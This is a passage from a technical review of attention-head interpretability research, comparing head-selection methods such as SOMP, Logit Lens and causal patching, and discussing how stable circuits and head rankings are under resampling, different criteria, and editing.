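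| Prompts | Heads inverted | SOMP | Logit Lens | Random (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 8 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| Web text | 16 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Web text | 32 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.13 |
| TET | 8 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| TET | 16 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| TET | 32 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

Changing the outputs of the selected heads reduced toxicity much more than changing those of random heads. SOMP's advantage over the Logit Lens was less consistent. The Logit Lens did slightly better with eight heads on TET, and the gap was wide only with 32 heads on TET. The two methods were also close on the held-out offensive words. With 32 heads, the Logit Lens made these words 22% rarer on web text and 41% rarer on TET, compared with 28% and 44% for SOMP.

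Inverting 32 random heads made answers to the web prompts more toxic. Maiorca suggests a plausible but untested explanation, that inverting the random sets, which exclude the toxic heads by design, disrupts non-toxic heads and so indirectly reinforces toxic behaviour.

More seriously, the experiment does not measure fluency or helpfulness. Each web text followed an instruction not to say anything nice, so an intervention that made the model worse at following instructions could also reduce toxicity. The comparison with random heads shows that general disruption is not enough to reduce toxicity, but it does not show that the selected heads affect only toxicity.

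### Image labels in LLaVA

LLaVA-NeXT-7B answers questions about images and uses Mistral 7B as its language model. Basile and colleagues asked it to classify images from six datasets by naming one of the listed classes. They selected heads for each dataset using the class names as the word list. The table shows the accuracy that remained after inversion, as a share of the original accuracy:

| Dataset | SOMP, 8 heads | SOMP, 16 | SOMP, 32 | Logit Lens, 32 | Random, 32 (median) |
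|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 1.02 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Aerial scenes (RESISC45) | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Textures (DTD) | 1.01 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.88 |

With 32 heads inverted, the model's accuracy on MNIST was little better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. The effect was weakest for textures, where inverting eight heads had no effect and inverting 16 had very little. Basile and colleagues take this as a hint that more heads are involved. On satellite images, inverting random heads reduced accuracy by a quarter, so much of the loss from inverting the selected heads may be due to general damage to the model.

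Changing the 32 heads selected by the Logit Lens lowered accuracy about as much as changing the 32 selected by SOMP on four of the six datasets. SOMP's advantage was clearer with fewer heads. With eight heads, the Logit Lens selection left accuracy unchanged on MNIST and at 0.48 on traffic signs, while SOMP's selection left it at 0.69 on MNIST and 0.01 on traffic signs.

A loss of accuracy here does not prove that the model stopped recognising the images. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the class name exactly, and the method had selected heads that write in the direction of the class names. Inverting those heads could prevent the model from writing "7" even if it still represented the digit correctly. Asking the model whether two images show the same digit would help distinguish a failure to recognise digits from a failure to name them.

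Changing random heads did far more damage in two other models. In Gemma 3 12B, changing 32 random heads left 0.61 of the original accuracy on satellite images and 0.41 on traffic signs. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it left 0.53 on textures and 0.38 on traffic signs. Changing the selected heads usually did much more damage, reducing Gemma 3's accuracy to zero on three datasets, but part of that damage would have happened with any heads. The selection also clearly failed in a Gemma 3 test with few heads, where inverting eight selected heads left accuracy on satellite images at 1.03 times its original value, slightly above the random median of 0.97.

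In the captioning tests, Basile and colleagues link the sensitivity of these models to their smaller number of heads. This is unlikely to be the whole reason, because 32 heads are 4.1% of the 784 heads in Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 3.1% of those in LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

### Heads shared between related datasets

If the method finds heads for a concept rather than for a dataset, related datasets should share heads. Basile and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard overlap, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. For the top 16 heads of LLaVA-NeXT-7B, handwritten digits and house numbers had an overlap of 0.68, or 13 shared heads. Satellite images and aerial scenes had an overlap of 0.39, or nine shared heads. No other pair of datasets shared more than four. Two random sets of 16 from 1,024 heads would share 0.25 heads on average, although sets confined to the same few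 layers would share more.

Shared class names explain some of this overlap. Both digit datasets use the digits as labels, so the method searched for nearly the same directions both times. A stronger test is to select heads on one dataset and invert them on another. This table shows the accuracy that remained with 16 heads inverted:

| Heads selected on | MNIST | SVHN | EuroSAT | RESISC45 | DTD | GTSRB |
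|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| SVHN | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| EuroSAT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| RESISC45 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 1.01 | 0.67 |
| DTD | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.94 | 1.01 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| GTSRB | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

The digit heads transfer well between datasets. Changing the outputs of heads selected on house numbers hurt performance on MNIST even more than changing those selected on MNIST itself, but hardly affected performance on satellite images, aerial scenes or textures. This is probably the best evidence of specificity in the image experiments.

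The traffic-sign results are harder to interpret. Changing the outputs of the digit heads reduced accuracy on signs to 0.53 and 0.40, and Basile and colleagues suggest that the model uses these heads to read the numbers on signs. But changing the heads for satellite images, aerial scenes and textures also reduced it to between 0.61 and 0.72, and none of those datasets involves reading numbers. Changing the traffic-sign heads barely affected accuracy on either digit dataset. Number recognition may explain the additional loss from the digit heads, but the sign task also appears fragile in general.

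### Colour words in captions

The captioning experiment is the closest to the question of which heads carry colours. Basile and colleagues had LLaVA-NeXT-7B describe photographs from the Flickr30k dataset and counted the colour words. They measured caption quality with CIDEr, which compares a caption with ones that people wrote for the same photograph. Both measures are shares of the original value:

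| Heads changed | Colour words, inverted | Quality, inverted | Colour words, amplified ×5 | Quality, amplified ×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOMP, 8 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 1.53 | 0.99 |
| SOMP, 16 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| SOMP, 32 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 2.44 | 0.89 |
| Logit Lens, 32 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1.19 | 0.82 |
| Random, 32 (median) | 1.21 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

In one example, inverting 16 heads changed the model's description from a dachshund in a pink sweater to a dachshund in a sweater. When the same heads were amplified, the model described the dog as black and brown and still mentioned the pink sweater.

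The effect on sentiment words was even stronger. Inverting eight heads reduced the number of sentiment words to 0.10 times the original with almost no loss of quality, and amplifying those heads raised it to 4.13 times. For words about quantity, inverting eight heads had little effect (0.84 times), but inverting 16 reduced the number to 0.10 times the original.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable when the target is colour. People often mention colours in captions, so even a perfect description that left them out would match the human captions less closely. The same applies to quantities, where inverting 32 heads lowered quality to 0.81. For sentiment, where quality stayed at 0.97, the human captions probably contain fewer sentiment words.

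CIDEr can also miss factual errors. With quantity heads amplified, a caption about two women walking dogs became one about three people walking two dogs. Another caption began with "Two Two men" and added that the cheque they were holding was for ten thousand dollars. Amplification shows that the heads can promote a kind of word, but not that the model uses those words correctly. A fair evaluation would also check whether the added colours or numbers match the picture.

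Basile and colleagues chose a factor of 5 as a compromise between increasing colour words and preserving quality. When they tried values from 2 to 8 on 32 colour heads, colour words increased smoothly with the factor, while quality fell by up to 12% for factors of 5 or less. The smooth increase makes it less likely that the effect depends on one extreme setting. However, they chose the factor on the same dataset that they report, so the size of the increase may be slightly overstated.

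### Comparing target loss with collateral loss

A result is specific if the intervention harms the concept much more than it harms everything else, and if random heads do not produce the same pattern. The easiest way to check this is to put the two losses side by side. Here are the figures for inverting colour heads in three models:

| Model and heads | Colour words lost | Caption quality lost |
|---|---|---|
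| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, 8 SOMP | 73% | 4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, 32 SOMP | 86% | 20% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, 32 Logit Lens | 46% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 12B, 8 SOMP | 67% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 12B, 32 SOMP | −6% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 12B, 32 random | 73% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 32 SOMP | 56% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 32 random | 49% | 62% |

In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, changing the 32 SOMP heads reduced caption quality by almost the same amount as changing the 32 Logit Lens heads, but removed nearly twice as many colour words. The similar quality loss makes this a fair comparison. Going from 8 to 32 SOMP heads removes another 13% of the colour words but loses another 16% of caption quality, so eight heads are the better choice for most purposes.

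The second column matters because broken captions contain few colour words. In Gemma 3, changing the random heads removed 73% of the colour words, more than changing the eight selected heads did, but it also destroyed most of the caption quality. For Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, Basile and colleagues report only settings in which changing the selected heads preserved more than half of the caption quality, so the published tables leave out the method's worst failures.

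The model's score on the control task must also be able to fall. GPT-2 small solved 99.5% of Huang's copying problems but none of the arithmetic problems used as the control. Its arithmetic accuracy could not fall, so if Huang had compared accuracies, any intervention that damaged copying would have looked specific to copying. Huang instead measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which can fall even when accuracy is zero.

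On that measure, ablating one of the top five heads reduced performance on held-out copying problems by an average of 0.41, compared with 0.05 for random heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets had as large an effect as the selected set. But ablating the selected heads also reduced performance on arithmetic by about 0.27, which leaves a difference of 0.14. The chance of a difference that large with random heads was 8%, and 27% in a larger repeat. The heads therefore affected copying, but the evidence did not show that the effect was specific to copying. Four of the five heads were in the first two layers, where heads tend to affect many tasks.

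Bair and colleagues report a much clearer contrast. Removing five mathematics heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its GSM8K score by 40.6 percentage points and its average on four general benchmarks by 1.0. Test format is unlikely to explain this difference. GSM8K requires a long chain of correct steps, which may be easier to disrupt than answers to the multiple-choice general benchmarks, but removing the same heads also lowered the score on a multiple-choice arithmetic test by 60.2 points. Scores on the general benchmarks can also fall sharply, since removing a single universal head in the second layer lowered their average by 37.9 points.

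It also helps to read the answers. With that universal head removed, the model answered every programming problem in one benchmark with the same function for testing whether a number is prime. From the accuracy score alone, this would look like a loss of coding ability, but the model had evidently stopped responding to the question.

### The missing comparison with causal selection

Basile and colleagues compare SOMP with random heads and an adapted Logit Lens, but not with heads selected by ablation, activation patching or gradient estimates of patching. The Waterbirds test of TextSpan and the inversion tests of SAMD also lack this comparison, so it is unclear whether a descriptive ranking finds better heads than a causal one or only needs fewer runs.

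The comparison need not take many evaluations. Bair and colleagues ablate random subsets of heads, record the model's score each time, and use a regression to estimate each head's contribution. The regression assumes that only a few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up. In one test on GSM8K, 100 such evaluations identified five heads whose removal lowered the score by 48.4 points. Ablating every head separately took 1,024 evaluations and identified heads whose removal lowered it by 47.9 points. Choosing the five heads one after another took 5,120 evaluations, and removing them lowered the score by 55.4 points.

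For colours, the score in each evaluation could be the number of colour words in 100 captions, so 100 evaluations would take 10,000 captions. Changing the outputs of heads selected this way might well remove more colour words than changing those of SOMP heads, since the method searches for that effect. Comparing how much caption quality drops with each set for the same reduction in colour words would be more informative.

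## Whether the same heads return with new inputs and other methods

Suppose a researcher ranks 1,024 attention heads by how closely they are tied to colours, using 500 questions, and keeps the top 16. If only half of those heads make the top 16 again with 500 new questions, the first list depended partly on the questions used. Researchers have run tests like this mainly on circuits selected by causal scores, and the results range from almost no overlap to identical circuits.

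The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap. Two top-16 lists that share 12 heads contain 16 + 16 − 12 = 20 different heads between them, so their overlap is 12/20, or 0.6, even though three quarters of each list returned. For two lists of length $k$ that share $s$ heads, the overlap is $s/(2k-s)$, which gives these values for $k=16$:

| Shared heads | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 0.60 |
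| 14 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 0.88 |

Two random lists of 16 from 1,024 heads would have an overlap of less than 0.01.

### Localisation as estimation

Méloux and colleagues treat the search for important components as a problem of statistical estimation. A patching score $S(h, x, x')$ describes one head on one pair of prompts. What the researcher wants is the average over every pair of the relevant kind, but since nobody can run them all, a sample of $n$ pairs has to stand in for it:

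$$\mu_h = \mathbb{E}\big[S(h, x, x')\big], \qquad \hat\mu_h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(h, x_i, x_i')$$

A selection rule, such as keeping the top 16 heads, then turns the estimates into a list. Small errors in the estimates can change which ones make the list.

The exact patching scores for edges in GPT-2 small varied across inputs on both the John and Mary task and Greater-than. The standard deviation of an edge's score was often about half its mean. With EAP, which approximates these scores using gradients, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

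Averaging reduces this variation quickly. If the standard deviation of a head's scores is half their mean, the standard error is 5% of the mean when averaging over 100 pairs and 1.6% when averaging over 1,000. Either error is easily small enough to tell an important head from an unimportant one.

A hundred pairs may not be enough to decide which head gets the last place on the list. Suppose the heads ranked 16th and 17th have true averages of 0.100 and 0.098, and each estimate has a standard error of about 0.005. If the errors are independent, the two heads come out in the wrong order about 39% of the time. It would take around 5,000 pairs for the gap to equal two standard errors of the difference. Swapping two nearly equal heads makes the list look unstable but should seldom matter for an intervention. Losing a head near the top is much more worrying.

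### Resampling the inputs

A bootstrap imitates the collection of new data. It draws inputs at random from the original dataset, with replacement, until the new dataset is as large as the old one. Some inputs then appear several times and others not at all. Méloux and colleagues did this 100 times and repeated the whole search for a circuit each time, using EAP-IG. Besides the John and Mary task and Greater-than, they used subject–verb agreement, where the model has to choose a verb form that matches a singular or plural noun. These are the average overlaps between pairs of circuits:

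| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Greater-than | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The overall average was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should have an average overlap of at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples to be called stable. Only one of the eight results in the table reaches 0.8.

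On the first two tasks, the Llama circuits' answers differed from the full model's on 66% to 80% of inputs, so part of the instability may come from the search failing to find good circuits. That can't be the whole explanation, because on Greater-than the answers differed on only 21% of inputs and the overlap was just as low.

The 0.561 figure may also be too low. When the researchers generated new datasets instead of resampling the old one, the average overlap was 0.790, and with paraphrased prompts it was 0.799. Bootstrap resampling is supposed to imitate new data, so the figures should have been similar. The circuits from new datasets were much more accurate too. For Llama 3.2 1B on the John and Mary task, the share of differing answers fell from 66% to 15%. The experiments therefore probably differed in something besides the resampling, perhaps the number of inputs.

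Changing the settings of the search could have a larger effect than changing the data. On Greater-than in the Instruct model, one version of EAP-IG found a circuit of 28 edges. Another version, which used the median score over the inputs instead of the sum and a different kind of replacement value, found a circuit of 10 edges. The two circuits shared three edges, a Jaccard overlap of 0.086. Jaccard overlap also falls when circuits differ in size, so it would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

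A small set of edges also recurred across circuits. The researchers extracted 330 circuits for Greater-than from GPT-2 small while varying several settings at once. Of the model's 32,491 edges, only 464 appeared in any circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. The edge from head 9.9 to the output appeared in 84%. Running the search once would not have distinguished this edge from those that appeared only occasionally.

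Some of the instability comes from the scoring formula. Wu and colleagues compared EAP-IG with their own variant, CEAP, on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. They drew four samples of 1,000 from about 10,000 inputs per task and found a circuit for each sample. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples as much as EAP-IG's in some cases and more in others, and they reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well.

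### Heads and MLPs return more often than single connections

Li and Subramani found much more consistency, largely because they looked at bigger units. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the top 10% of a model's heads and MLPs. The task's circuit consisted of the components that were kept for at least half of the examples. With EAP-IG, this circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components selected for a single example. The figure was 3.9% when they repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons.

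The models in this experiment had between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLPs, while even GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of edges. With fewer candidates, repeated selections are more likely to agree. This is encouraging for anyone who ranks whole heads, but MLPs made up a large part of these circuits, so the figure doesn't measure how often the heads alone would be selected again.

The result is weaker if we count only the components that appeared for all 1,000 examples, which on average covered 38.5% of a single example's circuit.

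Consistent components can also be uninformative. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 MLPs and 3 heads belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, which ranged from addition to science questions. One of these heads gave the start token 7.9 times as much attention as the body of the prompt. It would return in almost any resample, whatever the task, so its stability isn't evidence that it carries a particular concept.

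### New wordings

Resampling shows what happens with more inputs of the same kind, but not with kinds that the dataset lacks. Wu and colleagues examined the effect of different kinds of input by finding a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement sentences. The sentences came from several templates, which are fixed patterns with slots for different words. The circuits fell into two groups that corresponded to templates. They overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common across groups.

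This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrased prompts. The results probably differ because Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over a whole dataset before choosing edges, while Wu and colleagues chose edges for each sentence. Averages over two datasets can be similar even if the sentences within each dataset use quite different edges.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because nobody can test every possible wording. They also tried models that OpenAI researchers had trained to use fewer connections, hoping they would use one circuit for all templates. The overlap between templates rose as the models became sparser, but in one of the two tasks the overlap between unrelated tasks rose about as much, so the models may have been reusing the same few components for everything.

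Researchers ranking heads for colour should use several kinds of prompt and rank the heads separately for each kind before pooling the results. A head that ranks high for "What colour is a banana?" and low for "A ripe banana is" may respond to the word "colour" in the question.

### Different circuits that work equally well

Low overlap between circuits would matter less if they did the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this by varying only how common the words in a task were. The model saw five unrelated words followed by a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and had to produce the target. The researchers used words from four frequency bands, plus a control set that followed natural word frequencies. They drew three datasets for each condition and ran ACDC on each dataset in five Pythia models, which gave 75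 circuits.

Two circuits from the same band overlapped by 0.39 to 0.80 on average, depending on the model, and two from different bands overlapped by 0.37 to 0.76. In every model, the same-band average was only 0.01 to 0.03 higher, so drawing new words from the same band changed a circuit almost as much as switching to rarer or more common words.

The circuits nevertheless seemed to do the same job. Even edges that appeared in the circuits of only one frequency band helped with words from other bands. When Makou and colleagues added these edges to the core that all the conditions shared, other bands benefited 81% to 97% as much as the band the edges came from. In all but the smallest model, edges shared by most conditions were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits.

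To check whether their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components in six of these models, and the tests detected the difference in those six. The tests can still miss small effects or specialisation inside a component.

The details are promising for head rankings. The core included 85% to 100% of the well-known copying mechanism built around induction heads. The edges found in only one band came disproportionately from heads that attended mostly to the first token or spread their attention widely. Only 1% to 2% of these edges were stable across the three datasets. Keeping only the edges that most of the repeated searches selected raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

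Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes the idea that the circuits are interchangeable. The study used one model, GPT-2 small, and one task, the John and Mary prompts, and varied the analysis. It combined published options for seven choices, including the search objective, the type of ablation, the metric and the threshold. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

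Mahale also converted every circuit into a simple statement, of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, about where in the model the behaviour takes place and how many components it involves. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common in the late layers. Using the same metric throughout lowered the disagreement rate to 59.4%. Using the same sample of prompts lowered it by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the choice of analysis mattered far more than the sample of prompts.

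Differences in size explain much of this. A third of the circuits had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000. Even if a circuit of 10 edges lies entirely within one of 10,000, their overlap is only 0.001. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, the rate of disagreement fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The searches' results were clearly more consistent than random circuits, but the choice of layers was still far from settled.

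Mahale disputes the claim that circuits are interchangeable, reporting that two circuits agreed on which prompts they got right barely more often than chance would predict. However, the smallest circuits were right only about 51% of the time, and circuits that mostly guess will disagree whatever mechanism they contain. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, so comparing them mainly tests whether their few mistakes fall on the same prompts. By contrast, the circuits that Makou and colleagues compared recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy in all but the smallest model. Both conclusions may hold, since one good procedure can produce interchangeable circuits from different inputs even if different procedures do not.

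### A bootstrap for a head ranking

None of these studies resampled a SOMP ranking, so they do not show how stable such rankings are. Basile and colleagues do not report how many of the same heads they would select with other questions. The closest evidence is the overlap between the heads selected on related image datasets, such as the 13 of 16 heads shared by two sets of digit images.

SOMP's head rankings should be more stable than circuits, because SOMP involves no gradient approximation and no corrupted prompts, both of which add variation, and it ranks hundreds of heads rather than thousands of edges. But the heads that respond most selectively to a rare concept may have the least stable ranks. The head discussed earlier writes country directions only when the answer is a country, which is the case for 6% of the questions. A sample of 500 questions will contain about 30 of these, but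 could easily contain 25 or 35. If all the head's outputs have the same length, the explained share is 5% in a sample with 25 and 7% in a sample with 35. The share doesn't vary in this way for a head whose output is 6% explained by country directions on every question.

Bootstrapping a SOMP ranking takes very little computation if the word list is short enough for SOMP to use every word, because least squares then fits each input separately. For head $h$ and input $i$, let $t_{i,h}$ be the squared length of the output and $e_{i,h}$ the squared length of the part that the words explain. If a resample contains input $i$ a total of $c_i$ times, the explained share, with the mean kept, is

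$$\text{share}^*_h = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, e_{i,h}}{\sum_i c_i\, t_{i,h}}$$

so the researcher needs only two stored numbers per head and input, and doesn't have to run the model or SOMP again. Removing the mean requires recomputing it for every resample. With a longer list, SOMP has to run again each time because it may choose different words. The procedure is:

1. Record the outputs of all heads on $n$ inputs and calculate $e_{i,h}$ and $t_{i,h}$.
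2. Draw $n$ inputs with replacement, and use the same draw for every head. If several inputs belong together, such as five questions about one photograph, draw whole groups.
3. Calculate the shares, rank the heads and keep the top $k$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 100 times.
5. Report the average Jaccard overlap between pairs of lists and, for each head, the percentage of lists that include it.
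6. Repeat the procedure with unrelated word lists of the same length, to find heads that return for any concept.
7. Rank the heads again with another question format, another token position and half of the word list, because resampling the same data cannot reveal the effect of these choices.

The percentages in step 5 are more useful than the overlap. Suppose the same 12 heads appear in every top-16 list, but different heads take the last four places each time. The average overlap is 0.6, below the suggested minimum of 0.8, which would require 15 shared heads for lists of this length. Since the 12 heads are still perfectly stable, it makes sense to report them and drop the rest.

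A researcher can use the same resamples to include uncertainty about which heads are selected in the error bars of an ablation test. This involves ablating the heads on each list from perhaps 20 resamples and measuring the effect on separate inputs. Each additional list requires new runs of the model.

### When selection criteria disagree

Running two methods on more inputs cannot make them agree if they measure different things. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) looked for heads that follow whichever part of an image a model is describing. They gave six-panel comic strips to Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 1,152 heads, and asked it about each panel in turn. A head's gaze score is its average attention to the panel being asked about.

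They compared this score with two earlier criteria. Image Heads selects heads that attend to the image unusually strongly for their layer, and Localization Heads selects heads whose attention is concentrated in a small area. When the top ten heads from each method were compared, the gaze score and Localization Heads shared one head, and the other two pairs shared none. Each pair of top 100 lists shared between 26 and 43 heads, compared with about nine expected by chance, but only 13 heads appeared in all three lists.

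To test the lists, Gandikota and Bau forced the selected heads to attend to one panel and checked whether the model's answer described that panel:

| Heads redirected | Gaze score | Image Heads | Localization Heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.3% | 10.0% | 24.3% | 9.8% |
| 100 | 83.1% | 69.0% | 60.2% | 14.6% |
| 200 | 73.0% | 58.2% | 58.8% | 13.5% |

With ten heads, the three lists gave different results, and the Image Heads did no better than random heads. With 100, all three worked fairly well even though the lists differed. A successful intervention therefore doesn't show that the researcher has found the only suitable heads, or even the best ones. The test also favours the gaze score, since both the score and the intervention concern attention to a chosen panel.

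Criteria based on a head's output can disagree with causal ones just as strongly. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) ranked heads in two ways, using 1,050 prompts that expressed seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, in three formats (English, another language and multiple choice). One ranking used activation patching, as in the work on function vectors. The other used representational similarity analysis, which checks whether a head's outputs are more alike for prompts with the same relation than for prompts with different relations, whatever the format.

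In the two Llama and two Qwen models tested, the two top-20 lists shared 1, 0, 4 and 1 heads. The top-100 lists overlapped more than by chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, they shared 28 heads, while random lists would share about 10. Both rankings favoured similar layers, so a comparison by layer alone would have missed most of the disagreement.

Opiełka and colleagues also added up the average outputs of each set of heads and used the resulting vectors to steer Llama 3.1 70B towards giving antonyms. For the word "salty", the vector from the causal heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points when it was built from English examples, but mostly promoted an opening bracket when it was built from multiple-choice examples. The vector from the other heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points with either format. On average, though, the causal heads had the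 stronger effect when the examples and the prompt had the same format. Which set is better depends on whether the researcher wants the largest effect in one format or a moderate effect that carries over to others.

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* adds a third kind of score. People and 17 language models completed abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA followed by B. The researchers gave a head a higher score the more closely the similarities between its outputs for different patterns matched the similarities between people's EEG recordings for those patterns. These brain scores were almost uncorrelated with patching scores (0.017 on average). Their correlation with a score for representing the abstract pattern averaged 0.10 but ranged from −0.20 to 0.33 across models.

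The researchers then removed heads in the order of each ranking. Removing heads by patching score lowered accuracy by up to 43 percentage points more than removing random heads, compared with up to 21 points for the pattern score and 13 for the brain score. Heads chosen for what they represent therefore did contribute to the model's accuracy, but less than heads chosen for their effect. SOMP may do better than the pattern score because it looks for directions that feed directly into the scores of the answer words, but a comparison is needed to confirm this.

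Methods meant to measure the same thing can agree closely, but they don't always. In the same work, attribution patching and full activation patching shared 19 of their top 20 heads in Llama 3.1 70B, an overlap of 0.90. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the slope with a signal passed back through the layers under different rules. Both are meant to estimate the effect of patching, yet their circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23. Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so the choice of method affected the result more than the choice of task.

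### Localisation and editing

Another test of a localisation method is whether it predicts where edits to the model will work. Model editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer, such as a different city for the Space Needle. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to support editing the MLPs in the early to middle layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects.

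Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that tracing results do not indicate which layer to edit. They explain this by suggesting that an edit in one layer can override information held in earlier or later layers. They still see some value in tracing, because it drew attention to the MLPs at the last token of the subject, and the editing method that Meng and colleagues developed works better on average at that token than at others. But they argue that tracing and editing are suited to different questions. If so, a successful edit is not further evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

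Later work has mostly added to the doubt. Li and Subramani consider their results consistent with this finding, and warn that editing a component shared by many tasks may change unrelated behaviour. They think the warning applies less to methods that shift activations along a chosen direction. When Wu and colleagues tried to encourage plural verbs in one sentence by patching a circuit they had found on another, the model became more likely to use a singular verb.

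The gaze heads are a more favourable case, since the heads with the highest scores were also the best to redirect. This may be because Gandikota and Bau intervened on the same quantity they had measured. Inverting heads chosen by SOMP is similar, because it reverses the output along the same directions the score measures. There is less reason to expect the same ranking to predict which heads' weights to retrain to change the colour the model associates with bananas.

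## When a concept is not confined to a few heads

A ranking of 1,024 heads always has a top 16, even for a concept that no head specializes in. The list alone isn't enough to judge whether those 16 heads are mainly where the model represents colours, because it doesn't show how much the other 1,008 contribute.

### Reading the score curve

The simplest check is to plot all the scores in descending order. These are points on two invented curves:

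| Rank | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 9.1% |
| 4 | 31% | 8.6% |
| 5 | 7% | 8.5% |
| 16 | 5% | 7.6% |
| 17 | 5% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 5.8% |

For Concept A, four heads differ clearly from the rest, and keeping 16 would add 12 that barely differ from the next hundred. Concept B has no clear cutoff. Its top 16 heads would probably change with new inputs, and the next 16 would do almost as well.

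A flat curve can mean that the concept is spread over many heads, that the word list is poor, or that the inputs seldom involve the concept. Curves for random word lists of the same length help to distinguish these cases. If the random curves are as high as the colour curve, there is no sign that any of the heads write colours. If the colour curve lies well above them for hundreds of heads, the concept is probably spread out.

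A sharp drop can also mislead, because squaring the lengths hides small contributions. Suppose one head writes a vector of length 5 along "red" and 100 other heads each write a vector of length 0.1 in the same direction. The first head accounts for 25 of the 26 units of squared length, or 96%. But head outputs add up in the residual stream, and the 100 small vectors sum to a length of 10, twice that of the first. It therefore helps to plot a second curve showing the running total of the heads' direct contributions to the logits of the concept's words, measured against the average logit. In this example, the first head supplies only a third of the total.

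### Heads compared with random groups

The Hoyer sparsity index condenses the steepness of a curve into one number. For $n$ values $x_i$ it is

$$\frac{\sqrt{n} - \sum_i |x_i| \big/ \sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

which is 0 if all the values are equal and 1 if only one differs from zero. With 12 heads, three scoring 3 and nine scoring 1, the sum is 18, the square root of the sum of squares is 6, and the index is 0.19.

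*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui et al., 2026) applied this index to ViT-B, an image classifier with 12 layers of 12 heads. Its method, CODEC, uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each internal number contributes to the model's top prediction. A layer's heads produce 768 such numbers before the output matrix, 64 per head. The researchers summed the contributions within each head and calculated the index of the 12 sums for every image. For a baseline, they randomly divided the same 768 numbers into 12 groups.

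The heads' index was only slightly higher than that of random groups, and the difference was well within the variation from image to image. If heads were natural units, their index should have been clearly higher. The individual numbers were much more uneven, and their index sometimes exceeded 0.5. A prediction therefore depends mainly on relatively few numbers, but these are scattered across the heads. Melander and colleagues conclude that the heads are minimally specialised.

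That is a good reason to doubt that the head is the right unit, but the index measures whether a few heads in a layer dominate on a given image, not whether each head handles only one concept. If a layer had one head for colour, one for shape and so on, all contributing equally to the recognition of a robin, its index would be 0 even though each head handled only one concept. The index also compares heads only within a layer, so it can't show whether a few of the model's 144 heads account for most of the contribution to a concept.

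### Heads without a clear role

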